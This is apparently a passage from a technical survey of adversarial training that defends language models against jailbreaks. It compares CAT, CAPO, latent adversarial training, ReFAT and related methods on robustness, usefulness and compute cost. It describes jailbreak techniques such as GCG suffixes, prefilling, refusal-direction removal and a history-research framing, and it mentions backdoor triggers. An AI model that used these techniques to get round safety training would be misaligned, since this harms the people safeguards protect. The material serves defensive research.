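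The reference model gets the clean prompt, while the model in training gets the perturbed one. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave the reference the perturbed prompt in a DPO version of the method, training became unstable. They suggest that the reference has to supply roughly the probability a safe answer should have, which it can do only if it is not under attack. The example above makes this plausible. Under attack, the reference would also have a gap of −6, so a target of 2 would require a gap of only −4 from the trained model. The loss would then be zero even though the harmful answer was still about 55 times as likely as the refusal.

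### Choosing the radius

Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings, so a value of 0.1 means 10% of that length. This makes values comparable between models whose embeddings differ in scale. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a similar convention in its continued pretraining of GPT-2 Small, with radii of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length in each minibatch. Fu and Wang's radius of 0.05 is an absolute distance, so it is not directly comparable with these relative values.

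The original paper gives conflicting radii for Gemma and Phi-3-mini. Its main text reports 0.1 for both, but its table of settings lists 0.3 for both under CAT, and 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-mini under CAPO. Someone trying to reproduce the results for these two models would therefore have to try a threefold range of radii. The text and table agree on Mistral 7B (0.05) and Zephyr 7B (0.075).

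The paper's test of different radii is inconclusive because its main text and appendix contradict each other. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying the radius and $\beta$, and measured robustness by GCG's loss, which is higher when the attack is less successful. The main text reports that larger radii made the model more robust and less useful. In the appendix, however, GCG's loss fell from about 14.9 to almost zero as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, while MMLU accuracy rose from zero to about 39%. The main text is more plausible, because a larger radius gives the attacker strictly more options, and Fu and Wang found that the usefulness of Vicuna-7B fell quickly as they increased CAT's radius from zero to 0.1.

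A small $\beta$ sets a distant target, so the model becomes robust but loses almost all its other abilities. As $\beta$ rose from zero to 0.5, GCG's loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, and MMLU accuracy rose from about 25%, the level expected from random guessing, to 38%.

### How many steps, and whether the attack matters at all

Ten attack steps may be more than the method needs. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO using a single step as long as the radius, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after training with ten steps. The test used 40 requests, so the two versions differ by only four successful attacks, which is too few to show that one step is better. The one-step model lost slightly more general ability, as its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the ten-step model. One-step training is a promising way to save compute, but the experiment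 covered only one small model and one attack.

Fine-tuning a model to prefer refusals could make it more robust even without perturbations. To test this, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but without the attack, changing nothing else. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40, so CAPO's gain on this model comes almost entirely from the perturbations. Nobody ran the same control for CAT, whose losses push the model harder toward refusing.

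Training might also have made the gradients useless to an attacker without making the model more robust. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues ran embedding attacks on the trained models with no limit on the size of the perturbations. The attack's loss fell to zero on every model, so an attacker could still use the gradients to get harmful answers. This also shows that the models could not resist arbitrarily large perturbations.

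### Later changes to CAT

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) removes the radius during training as well. Its method applies a modified version of CAT to a wider range of harmful prompts. The nominal radius is 10 million, so only the number and size of the steps limit the attack, and there is one fewer setting to tune.

The resulting perturbations can be far larger than the original ones. With the sign rule, ten of the original steps change each number in an embedding by at most 0.01 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, or 0.001 for Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. Hu and colleagues' CAT runs take 20 steps of 0.1, so the same rule allows a change of up to 2. An attack this large can move an embedding far from the original token, unlike the attack in the worked example, which stayed close.

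They also dropped the cut-offs, which they found improved robustness, and replaced the utility loss. The original utility loss trains the model to reproduce UltraChat's machine-written answers. This can change how the model behaves even on requests that have nothing to do with safety, as Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledged. Hu and colleagues' replacement uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

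$$L_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}$ is a set of ordinary prompts, again from UltraChat, and $p_{\theta_0}$ and $p_\theta$ are the output distributions of the original and trained models. The loss is zero when the two distributions match, so minimizing it keeps the trained model's responses close to the original's. Unlike CAPO's implicit penalty, which applies to harmful prompts, this loss applies directly to the prompts where the developer wants nothing to change. This may be why Hu and colleagues could train without cut-offs and with only one ordinary example per harmful one.

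With these changes, CAT lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3 8B only from 63.8% to 63.7%. In *MIXAT*, CAT lowered the same model's score from 60.8% to 58.0%. The comparison suggests that the KL term preserves knowledge better, but the two versions also differ in radius, data mix and quantisation. Over-refusal still increased with the KL term. The share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered, which superficially resemble dangerous ones, fell from 66% to 46%. Hu and colleagues based their changes on preliminary experiments and made them together, so the separate effect of each is unclear.

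Fu and Wang's ER-CAT (embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training) keeps the radius and the cut-offs but adds a penalty on the embedding matrix $W^E$, the table that holds all the token embeddings:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\underbrace{\alpha\,(L_{\text{toward}}+L_{\text{away}})+L_{\text{utility}}}_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i(W^E)-\bar{\sigma}(W^E)\big)^2.$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the weight of the safety losses and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, so neither has its earlier meaning. The singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along $d$ perpendicular directions, and $\bar{\sigma}$ is their mean. The penalty is zero if the matrix stretches its input equally in every direction. Fu and Wang derived the penalty from a theoretical bound on the model's error under attack. The bound is tighter when no singular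 value is very large or very small.

The penalty can work only if training changes the embeddings, so Fu and Wang applied LoRA to the embedding layer and to the query and key matrices of the attention layers. The penalty changed the embedding matrix as intended. The largest singular values fell, the smallest rose, and the mean changed by less than 2%. The stable mean suggests that training did not weaken the attack just by enlarging all the embeddings, which would have made the fixed perturbation radius smaller relative to them.

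The benefit to the finished models is less clear. The table compares ER-CAT with CAT, both with the looser cut-offs. The win rate again measures usefulness, and GCG's ASR is averaged over five replies to each attack. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG ASR, CAT | GCG ASR, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
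| Llama-2-7B | 67.5 | 65.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7 | 29.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1 | 74.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B did become much more useful with little change in GCG's success, and Llama-2-7B became more robust with little loss of usefulness. But Llama-3.1-8B lost a third of its win rate while gaining one point of robustness against GCG.

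It is also uncertain whether the penalty caused the improvements. Fu and Wang weighted the safety losses at 0.5 for CAT but only 0.1 for ER-CAT, and the lower weight alone could preserve more of the model's usefulness. Varying the weight of the penalty made little consistent difference. On Vicuna-7B, a penalty weight of 0.2 gave a win rate of 59.0% and a GCG success rate of 13.8%, while a penalty weight of 1.0 gave 59.7% and 16.2%. Fu and Wang attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales gradients. Running ordinary CAT with a safety weight of 0.1 would show how much the penalty contributes.

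## Perturbing hidden layers instead of the input

CAT and its variants perturb the embeddings before the model processes the request. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the residual stream at one or more layers, after the model has partly processed the request. The residual stream is a vector that the model keeps for each token. It starts as the token's embedding and changes as each layer adds its output, so CAT is in effect LAT at layer zero.

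Perturbing hidden layers is useful because their vectors represent more than individual words. A token has the same input embedding wherever it appears, so the embeddings of a request represent its words but not their combined meaning. After some layers, the vectors also reflect the surrounding text, and some directions in them correlate with properties of the whole request, such as whether it is harmful. A small perturbation along such a direction might imitate the effect of many different jailbreaks at once.

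Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argued that some failures are hard to find by searching over inputs but easier to trigger by changing hidden activations. Many of the resulting activations cannot arise from any real text. Casper and colleagues count this as a strength because training can then cover failures for which nobody has found an input. A drawback is that some of the training may go into activations that never occur.

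### Untargeted LAT

In the first version for large language models, the attack is untargeted and only makes the desired answer $y$ less likely:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ -\log f_\theta\big(y\mid h_\ell(x)+\delta\big),$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$. Casper and colleagues searched with PGD and clipped the perturbed activations to the range found in the unperturbed batch, so that the attack would not drift into a region the model never uses.

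They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, and planted eight trojans, which are keywords that trigger memorised nonsense. They then tried to make the model forget the undesirable texts and the trojans by training it on desirable texts alone while perturbing either the embeddings or layer 4 of 32. On one dataset, perturbing layer 4 gave a better trade-off between forgetting undesirable text and keeping ordinary performance. On the other, the two methods did about equally well. For removing trojans, each method did better on one dataset, and some settings of both methods strengthened the trojans.

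These results give only modest support to the argument for perturbing deeper layers. The experiments included no jailbreaks, and the best layers in the language models were early ones, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. If abstract meaning were the main advantage, one might expect layers nearer the middle to do better. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than embedding-space training and sensitive to the choice of layer, with no principled way to set the radius.

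### Targeted LAT

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific harmful answer $\hat{y}$, as in CAT. Their attacker also pushes down the refusal $y$:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \Big[\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid h(x)+\delta)+\log\big(1-f_\theta(y\mid h(x)+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The attack optimises perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. The researchers had found that four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than one. Each layer has its own limit on the length of the perturbations, which the researchers chose by trying several values. The attack adds perturbations only at the positions of the prompt's tokens, not at those of the answer.

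Training then minimises a toward loss and an away loss under the attack. The away loss has the same flattening form as in R2D2. To preserve ordinary behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on UltraChat answers. For Llama-3-8B they used a KL penalty instead, which generally worked better.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) count 11 forward and 11 backward passes per LAT training step in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. That corresponds to ten attack steps and one weight update.

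### How LAT compared with the alternatives

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training without attacks, R2D2, embedding-space training, and embedding-space training with LAT added. GCG's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 16.8% before training to 0.7% after R2D2 and 1.9% after embedding-space training. PAIR's fell from 17.7% to 6.5% and 3.0%, respectively. Adding LAT gave the lowest average ASR, and the resulting model matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and usefulness.

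LAT also needed far less computation than R2D2. Embedding-space training, with or without LAT, took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The difference in actual processor time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as much as LAT.

The comparison on Llama-3-8B covered only refusal training and the combined method. All figures are percentages. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance and adds a GCG suffix.

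| Measure | No further training | Refusal training | Embedding-space training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, ASR | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR, ASR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling, ASR | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG, ASR | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG, ASR | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The combined method was more robust but scored about 2.5 points lower on MMLU. The Llama-3 experiments did not include embedding-space training alone as a control, so it is unclear from them how much the hidden-layer perturbations contributed. Refusal training accounts for much of the improvement against GCG and prefilling.

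The ASR figures also depend heavily on the grader. These come from StrongREJECT, which automatically scores how far a reply helps with a harmful request. With the HarmBench grader, PAIR's ASR on the original Llama-3-8B was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the methods compared similarly under both graders. Users could still jailbreak the trained model in simple ways, such as by claiming to be studying twentieth-century history and asking how a Molotov cocktail is created.

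In another test on Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT harmed general performance less than targeted LAT. It was similarly or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much less robust against GCG and prefilling. Targeting a specific harmful answer during training therefore seems to matter most against attacks that try to force such an answer.

LAT also helped with backdoors, where a secret trigger makes a model behave harmfully. Sheshadri and colleagues further trained five backdoored models without using the triggers. For one of them, ordinary DPO preference training raised the safety score of the triggered replies from −12.9 to −8.7, while DPO with LAT raised it to 2.7. This is good evidence that hidden-layer perturbations can protect against inputs the trainer does not know.

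### Trouble reproducing LAT, and a direct comparison with CAT

Other researchers have had difficulty reproducing these results. In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues measured a worst-case ASR of 40% for the released Llama-3-8B LAT model and 67.5% for a version they trained themselves with the public code. The difference may partly reflect a trade-off between robustness and answering harmless prompts, since the released model answered only 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts and the retrained one answered 84%.

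Zephyr 7B was even harder to defend. One LAT version trained with the KL penalty kept most of its MMLU score but had a worst-case ASR of 97.5%. Another, trained on ordinary answers instead of with the penalty, had a worst-case ASR of 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, about what random guessing would give.

The retrained models allow a fairly direct comparison of LAT and CAT on the same base models. The first five rows give ASR, and all figures are percentages.

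| Measure | Llama-3-8B, CAT | Llama-3-8B, LAT | Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | Qwen2.5-14B, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 27.5 |
| PAIR | 70.0 | 37.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |
| TAP | 47.5 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 30.0 |
| PAP | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Worst case | 82.5 | 67.5 | 92.5 | 75.0 |
| XSTest prompts answered | 48.4 | 84.4 | 52.4 | 78.8 |
| MMLU accuracy | 58.0 | 55.9 | 76.5 | 72.7 |

LAT did better against PAIR and TAP, which reword the request, and CAT did better against GCG's suffixes. The gap for PAIR is 12 or 13 requests out of 40, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. These results fit the idea that hidden layers represent meaning more directly, but PAP also rewords requests and showed no difference between the two methods. The methods also differed in training data and losses, so the location of the perturbation may not be the cause.

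Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used LAT as a baseline for their own defence, which adjusts a model's activations while it runs. LAT reached higher peak safety than their defence on three of four models. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but LAT left the model markedly less useful.

### ReFAT: computing the direction instead of searching

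Yu and colleagues removed the inner search altogether. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), builds on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a model refuses. At each layer, this direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests:

$$r_\ell=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}}h_\ell(x).$$

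Here $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are sets of harmful and harmless requests, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the user's message. Subtracting $r_\ell$ from the average harmful activation gives the average harmless one, so the later layers receive an activation like that of a harmless request. ReFAT subtracts $r_\ell$ during training and teaches the model to refuse the harmful request anyway.

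Yu and colleagues gave two reasons to think this imitates real jailbreaks. Successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written attacks all shifted the activations in roughly the direction of $-r_\ell$. When they reset only the component along $r_\ell$ to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. The second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the attacks depend on this shift.

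They also argued that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, because refusal directions from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random ones. This is a weak test because most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little effect, and a gradient search might find much more damaging ones.

During training, ReFAT applies the subtraction to harmful requests half the time, across roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. It recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction changes as the weights are updated. ReFAT uses a toward loss and a utility loss but no away loss, so it needs no harmful answers. It adds only about half a forward pass per training step.

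The table gives ASR in per cent on Llama-3-8B for 400 requests, averaged over three graders. In the last row, the attacker removes the refusal direction from the finished model.

| Attack | No further training | Refusal training | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
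| Refusal direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 10.4 |

ReFAT's advantage in the last row is unsurprising, because it trains against that attack. Its lower ASR for PAIR is more informative, and this was also lower than CAT's on Mistral-7B (21.8% vs. 45.7%) and Gemma-7B (8.8% vs. 14.8%). Refusal training on the same requests barely helped Llama-3-8B, so the gain comes from the subtraction.

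Here LAT did slightly better than CAT against GCG and slightly worse against PAIR, the reverse of the pattern in the retrained models. Yu and colleagues used the released LAT model but trained CAT on their own data, so neither comparison shows which location is better to perturb. LAT's 45.0% in the last row is more informative, because it shows that training against perturbations in four hidden layers gave little protection against a different change to the hidden layers.

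Some GCG suffixes still broke the ReFAT model by making it answer in Italian or in slang. The requests used to compute the refusal direction were very different from these prompts, and Yu and colleagues suggested using more varied requests.

### Target-free LAT: many directions at once

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) see this narrowness as a general problem. Targeted LAT steers the model towards fixed harmful answers and ReFAT mostly produces direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks can also lead a model to answer in code, in another language or in character.

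Their attacker learns 64 directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each of length 1. It adds one direction at a time, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to every token's activation at layer 10 and measures how the activations change at layer 20. Averaging this change over eight harmful requests gives a vector $c_k$ for each direction. The attacker then takes ten steps to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix of these vectors, which is the sum of its singular values:

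$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K}\ \big\|[c_1,\dots,c_K]\big\|_*.$$

The nuclear-norm objective rewards directions whose effects are large, consistent across requests and different from one another. For example, if two directions each cause a change of length 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ when the changes are identical and 2 when they are perpendicular.

This objective doesn't measure harm. But the model normally refuses these requests, so a large change in its behaviour often means it stops refusing. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 72% after two steps. Different directions produced code, role-play, other languages or direct compliance.

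The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all these directions. It also applies the directions to ordinary requests, where a KL loss keeps the answers close to the original model's. CAT and targeted LAT do not perturb ordinary requests.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The attack rows show average StrongREJECT scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The CodeChameleon attack disguises a harmful request as a programming task. The last row gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding OR-Bench requests that the model refused.

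| Test | No further training | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| Other languages | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| Over-refusal | 5.6 | 21.5 | 16.7 | 12.5 |

The largest difference was on CodeChameleon, where targeted LAT and ReFAT barely helped. DAT, which is Hu and colleagues' extension of CAT, scored 19.4. The result held on Llama-3-8B, where targeted LAT scored 19.2 and the target-free version scored 8.3, and on Mistral-7B, where they scored 22.8 and 8.9. The over-refusal figures may make the new method look better than it is, because its training data included other OR-Bench prompts.

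Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity. In an ablation, 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as the full set of 512, and both worked better than a single targeted direction. The ablation did not test 64 similar directions, so it shows that a few dozen are enough but not that they have to be dissimilar. The single direction is also a simpler attack than the original targeted LAT, which perturbs four layers.

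On Qwen2.5-7B, robustness improved as the perturbation strength $\lambda$ rose to 15, then declined slightly as stronger perturbations made the model behave less coherently.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like other forms of LAT, adds vectors to activations and so explores only straight-line directions near the model's existing representations. The effects of real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated, curved patterns. Using more directions covers more of the nearby space, but the perturbations are still local and linear. Chen and colleagues suggest perturbations that adapt to each input or combine in non-linear ways, but have not yet tested either.

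## What each method costs in computation

Training on perturbed embeddings or hidden layers is attractive largely because it takes little computation. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving over R2D2, counting forward passes, which run the model once, and backward passes, which compute the gradients. The reported saving in processor time is much smaller, about tenfold.

### Counting passes

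R2D2 updates a suffix with five GCG iterations. Each iteration takes one backward pass and 513 forward passes, one for the current prompt and 512 for the candidates, so the attack takes 5 × 514 = 2,570 passes in total. CAT's attack takes 20 passes, two for each of its ten steps, so a single R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as many.

This compares CAT's complete attack with a brief update of a stored suffix. A full GCG attack of 500 iterations would take 257,000 passes.

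For a whole training run, the formulas of Xhonneux and colleagues amount to

$$N=T\,\big[\,2\,(b_u+2b_h)+b_h A\,\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps, $b_u$ and $b_h$ are the numbers of ordinary and harmful examples per step, and $A$ is the number of passes per attack. Each harmful example counts twice in the first term because the refusal and the harmful answer need separate passes.

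| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Ordinary examples per step | 224 | 54 | 0 |
| Harmful examples per step | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes per training step | 82,816 | 300 | 1,536 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

R2D2 takes 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT. CAPO needs more passes than CAT because it attacks 64 examples at every training step instead of eight. Taking one attack step instead of ten would cut CAPO's total to 138,240 passes.

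The count has two small errors. CAT's batch should contain 56 ordinary examples, not 54, which adds about 1%. The CAPO figure leaves out the reference model's forward passes, which would add about 8% if the trainer recomputed them at every step.

### How many attacks R2D2 really ran

A larger problem is the assumed size of the R2D2 run. Xhonneux and colleagues took the batch size from the project's code repository and assumed that all 32 harmful prompts receive five GCG iterations at each of 2,000 steps. *HarmBench* describes 500 steps, with eight prompts updated in each. At 2,570 passes per prompt per step, that makes 500 × 8 × 2,570 = 10.28 million attack passes, a sixteenth of the published count.

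If the rest of the batch was as Xhonneux and colleagues describe, the whole run took about 10.6 million passes, 45 times CAT's total and 19 times CAPO's. *MIXAT* also lists 2,000 steps for R2D2, but *HarmBench* is the better source because it reports its own training run.

A backward pass also takes more computation than a forward pass. Nearly all of R2D2's attack passes are forward passes, while half of CAT's are backward. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computation they use, counts a backward pass as two, three or four forward passes. The choice changes the computation for a GCG iteration by only about 1% on large models, but it matters much more for CAT. An R2D2 attack takes 86 times as much computation as a CAT attack if a backward pass counts as two forward passes, and 52 times as much if it counts as four.

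Longer inputs also take more computation, and CAT's ordinary conversations can be up to 256 tokens long. GCG's 512 candidates are independent, so a processor can evaluate many of them at once, but CAT's ten steps have to run in order because each starts from the previous step's perturbation.

### Measured time and money

In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues list these costs for models with 7 billion parameters:

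| | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8 A100s | 2 A100s |
| Training time | 16 h | 6 h 40 min |
| GPU-hours | 128 | 13.3 |
| Estimated cost | $192 | $20 |

Training with R2D2 took 9.6 times as many GPU-hours (training time multiplied by the number of graphics processors) as training with CAT. Dékány and colleagues ran CAT themselves but took R2D2's time from *HarmBench*, so the comparison covers two different codebases.

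Xhonneux and colleagues' timings suggest a far larger gap. On one A100 with Mistral 7B, they measured 1,567.8 seconds for an R2D2 training step and 3.2 seconds for a CAT step. At those speeds, 2,000 steps of R2D2 would take 871 GPU-hours and 780 steps of CAT would take 42 minutes, a ratio of more than 1,200. The reported R2D2 run used about a seventh of the computation this implies, and the CAT run in *MIXAT* used about 19 times as much. Together, these two differences fully explain why the ratio between the reported runs is ten instead of 1,200.

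The smaller number of attacks can explain why R2D2's reported 128 GPU-hours is less than the 218 that 500 steps would take at 1,568 seconds each. Attacks take up nearly all of each step, so updating eight prompts instead of 32 would reduce the total to roughly 54 GPU-hours. The reported figure lies between these two estimates.

GCG's speed also varies a lot between implementations. *HarmBench* reports 20 minutes for one attack on an A100, which is 2.4 seconds per iteration if the attack ran for 500 iterations. The evaluation time in *MIXAT* works out to 4.3 seconds per iteration, and the training step that Xhonneux and colleagues timed works out to 9.8. At the fastest of these speeds, R2D2's 20,000 iterations would take about 13 of its 128 GPU-hours. Much of the remaining time may have gone into ordinary training, since R2D2 also turns a base model into a chat model.

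In *MIXAT*, a CAT step took about 32 seconds on two processors, compared with 3.2 seconds on one in the original measurement. Dékány and colleagues also trained the same model on PAP's reworded requests, with no embedding attack, and those steps took 34 seconds on the same hardware. Most of the time was therefore probably spent on something common to both runs, such as splitting the work between two processors, rather than on the embedding attack.

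The run on reworded requests cost $8.90, less than half as much as CAT, though it had 300 steps and CAT had 760. Generating the rewordings cost less than a dollar, so the high cost of adversarial training on real text comes from GCG's search rather than the training itself.

### A comparison in one setup

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in a common setup. It counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs), or individual arithmetic operations, in each training step, a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware. The models were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so the absolute numbers do not carry over to chat models. The table gives FLOPs per training step, in trillions.

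| Model | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | R2D2 ÷ CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750.4 | 184.5 | 167.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 331.2 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 4.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 161.7 | 32.2 | 28.6 | 5.0 |

R2D2's extra computation did not make the classifiers more robust. GCG succeeded on 58% of inputs against the Llama model trained with R2D2 and 8% against the one trained with CAT. On each of the other two models, GCG's success rate was the same for both training methods. He et al. note that R2D2 might improve with more training.

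The highest ratio in measured time comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that R2D2 took about 36 times as long as LAT. Someone planning a training run can therefore expect a GCG-based method to take 4 to 40 times as long as an embedding-space or latent one, depending on the settings, rather than several hundred times as long.

### Larger models

The next table, again from *MIXAT*, gives the estimated cost of a complete run in dollars. The paper introduces the MixAT method, which perturbs the embeddings of both plain and reworded requests.

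| Model | CAT | LAT | Reworded requests only | MixAT | MixAT with 10% GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 20.0 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.3 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.7 | 11.3 | 25.4 | 30.2 | 242.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 113.3 | – | 30.4 | 52.7 | – |

Dékány and colleagues conclude that computing requirements grow roughly in proportion to model size. The clearest evidence is the comparison between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, a 2.3-fold increase in size, because both were trained on the same hardware: two H200s, a newer processor with more memory. CAT's training time doubled from 5 hours 40 minutes to 11 hours 20 minutes, and MixAT's rose from 3 hours to 5 hours 15 minutes. CAT's memory use rose from 93 to 151 gigabytes, and MixAT's doubled from 99 to 198.

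The costs for the smaller models are less informative because the hardware differs. On Llama3-8B, the same MixAT training cost $21.90 on three A100s and $8.30 on one H200. If cost rose in proportion to model size, CAT would cost about $250 on a model with 70 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to try models of that size.

Differences between the columns partly reflect the number of training steps. LAT uses little compute because its runs have only 100 steps, compared with 760 for CAT and 300 for the others. On Qwen2.5-14B, each LAT step took longer than a CAT step (81 GPU-seconds compared with 54).

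Fu and Wang report much shorter CAT runs, from 336 seconds for Gemma-2B to 988 seconds for Vicuna-7B. Their penalty on the embedding matrix adds between 87 and 203 seconds, depending on the model. The increase is 9% for Vicuna-7B and 36% for Gemma-2B. They applied LoRA to fewer parts of the model than Xhonneux and colleagues did, so their times aren't directly comparable with those in *MIXAT*. Across the two sets of measurements, training a 7-billion-parameter model with CAT can take from about a quarter of an hour to most of a working day.

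### Adding a small share of GCG

Dékány and colleagues also tested a version of MixAT in which 10% of the harmful examples had GCG suffixes. On one H200, this increased the training time for Zephyr-7B from 2 hours 5 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 7.7. The factor was also 7.7 for Llama3-8B and was 8.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. The paper's text describes the increase as fivefold in one place and eightfold in another, and its cost table supports the eightfold figure.

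The increase would have been larger if each attack had run for the usual 500 iterations instead of 100. If the batches had the same composition as CAT's, the run included about 240 GCG attacks, and each added about three and a half minutes.

Pass counts can be a misleading guide to running time, and this comparison is the clearest evidence because the code and hardware stayed the same. If each iteration tested 512 candidates, the 240 attacks took about 12.3 million passes, while the rest of the run took about 91,000. The attacks therefore increased the number of passes about 135-fold but the time less than eightfold. Each added pass took about 4 milliseconds, compared with about 80 milliseconds per pass in the original run.

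### Making the cheap attack cheaper

The attack still takes up most of the computation in LAT, about two-thirds for an eight-step attack, as He et al. estimate. To reduce this, they searched for the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the feed-forward neurons removed, and then applied it to the full model. They also trained a small correction to the hidden activations instead of training the model's weights.

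Together the changes reduced FLOPs per step by 29.6% on average and peak memory by 57% to 74%. But GCG succeeded more often than it did against models trained with ordinary LAT, at 15% instead of 2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 33% instead of 14% on Pythia-1.4B. Removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter raised the Pythia figure to 89%, so there is little room to save more computation by removing more neurons.

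Even an attack that takes little computation is not worth adding if training on fixed text works as well. *SecPO* (2026) examines defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The researchers added ten trainable embeddings to each example, which takes less computation than GCG, and trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Across six configurations, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after DPO on fixed text alone. The experiment covers one model and a different kind of attack, but it shows that the extra passes through the model can bring no benefit.

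### Evaluation can cost more than training

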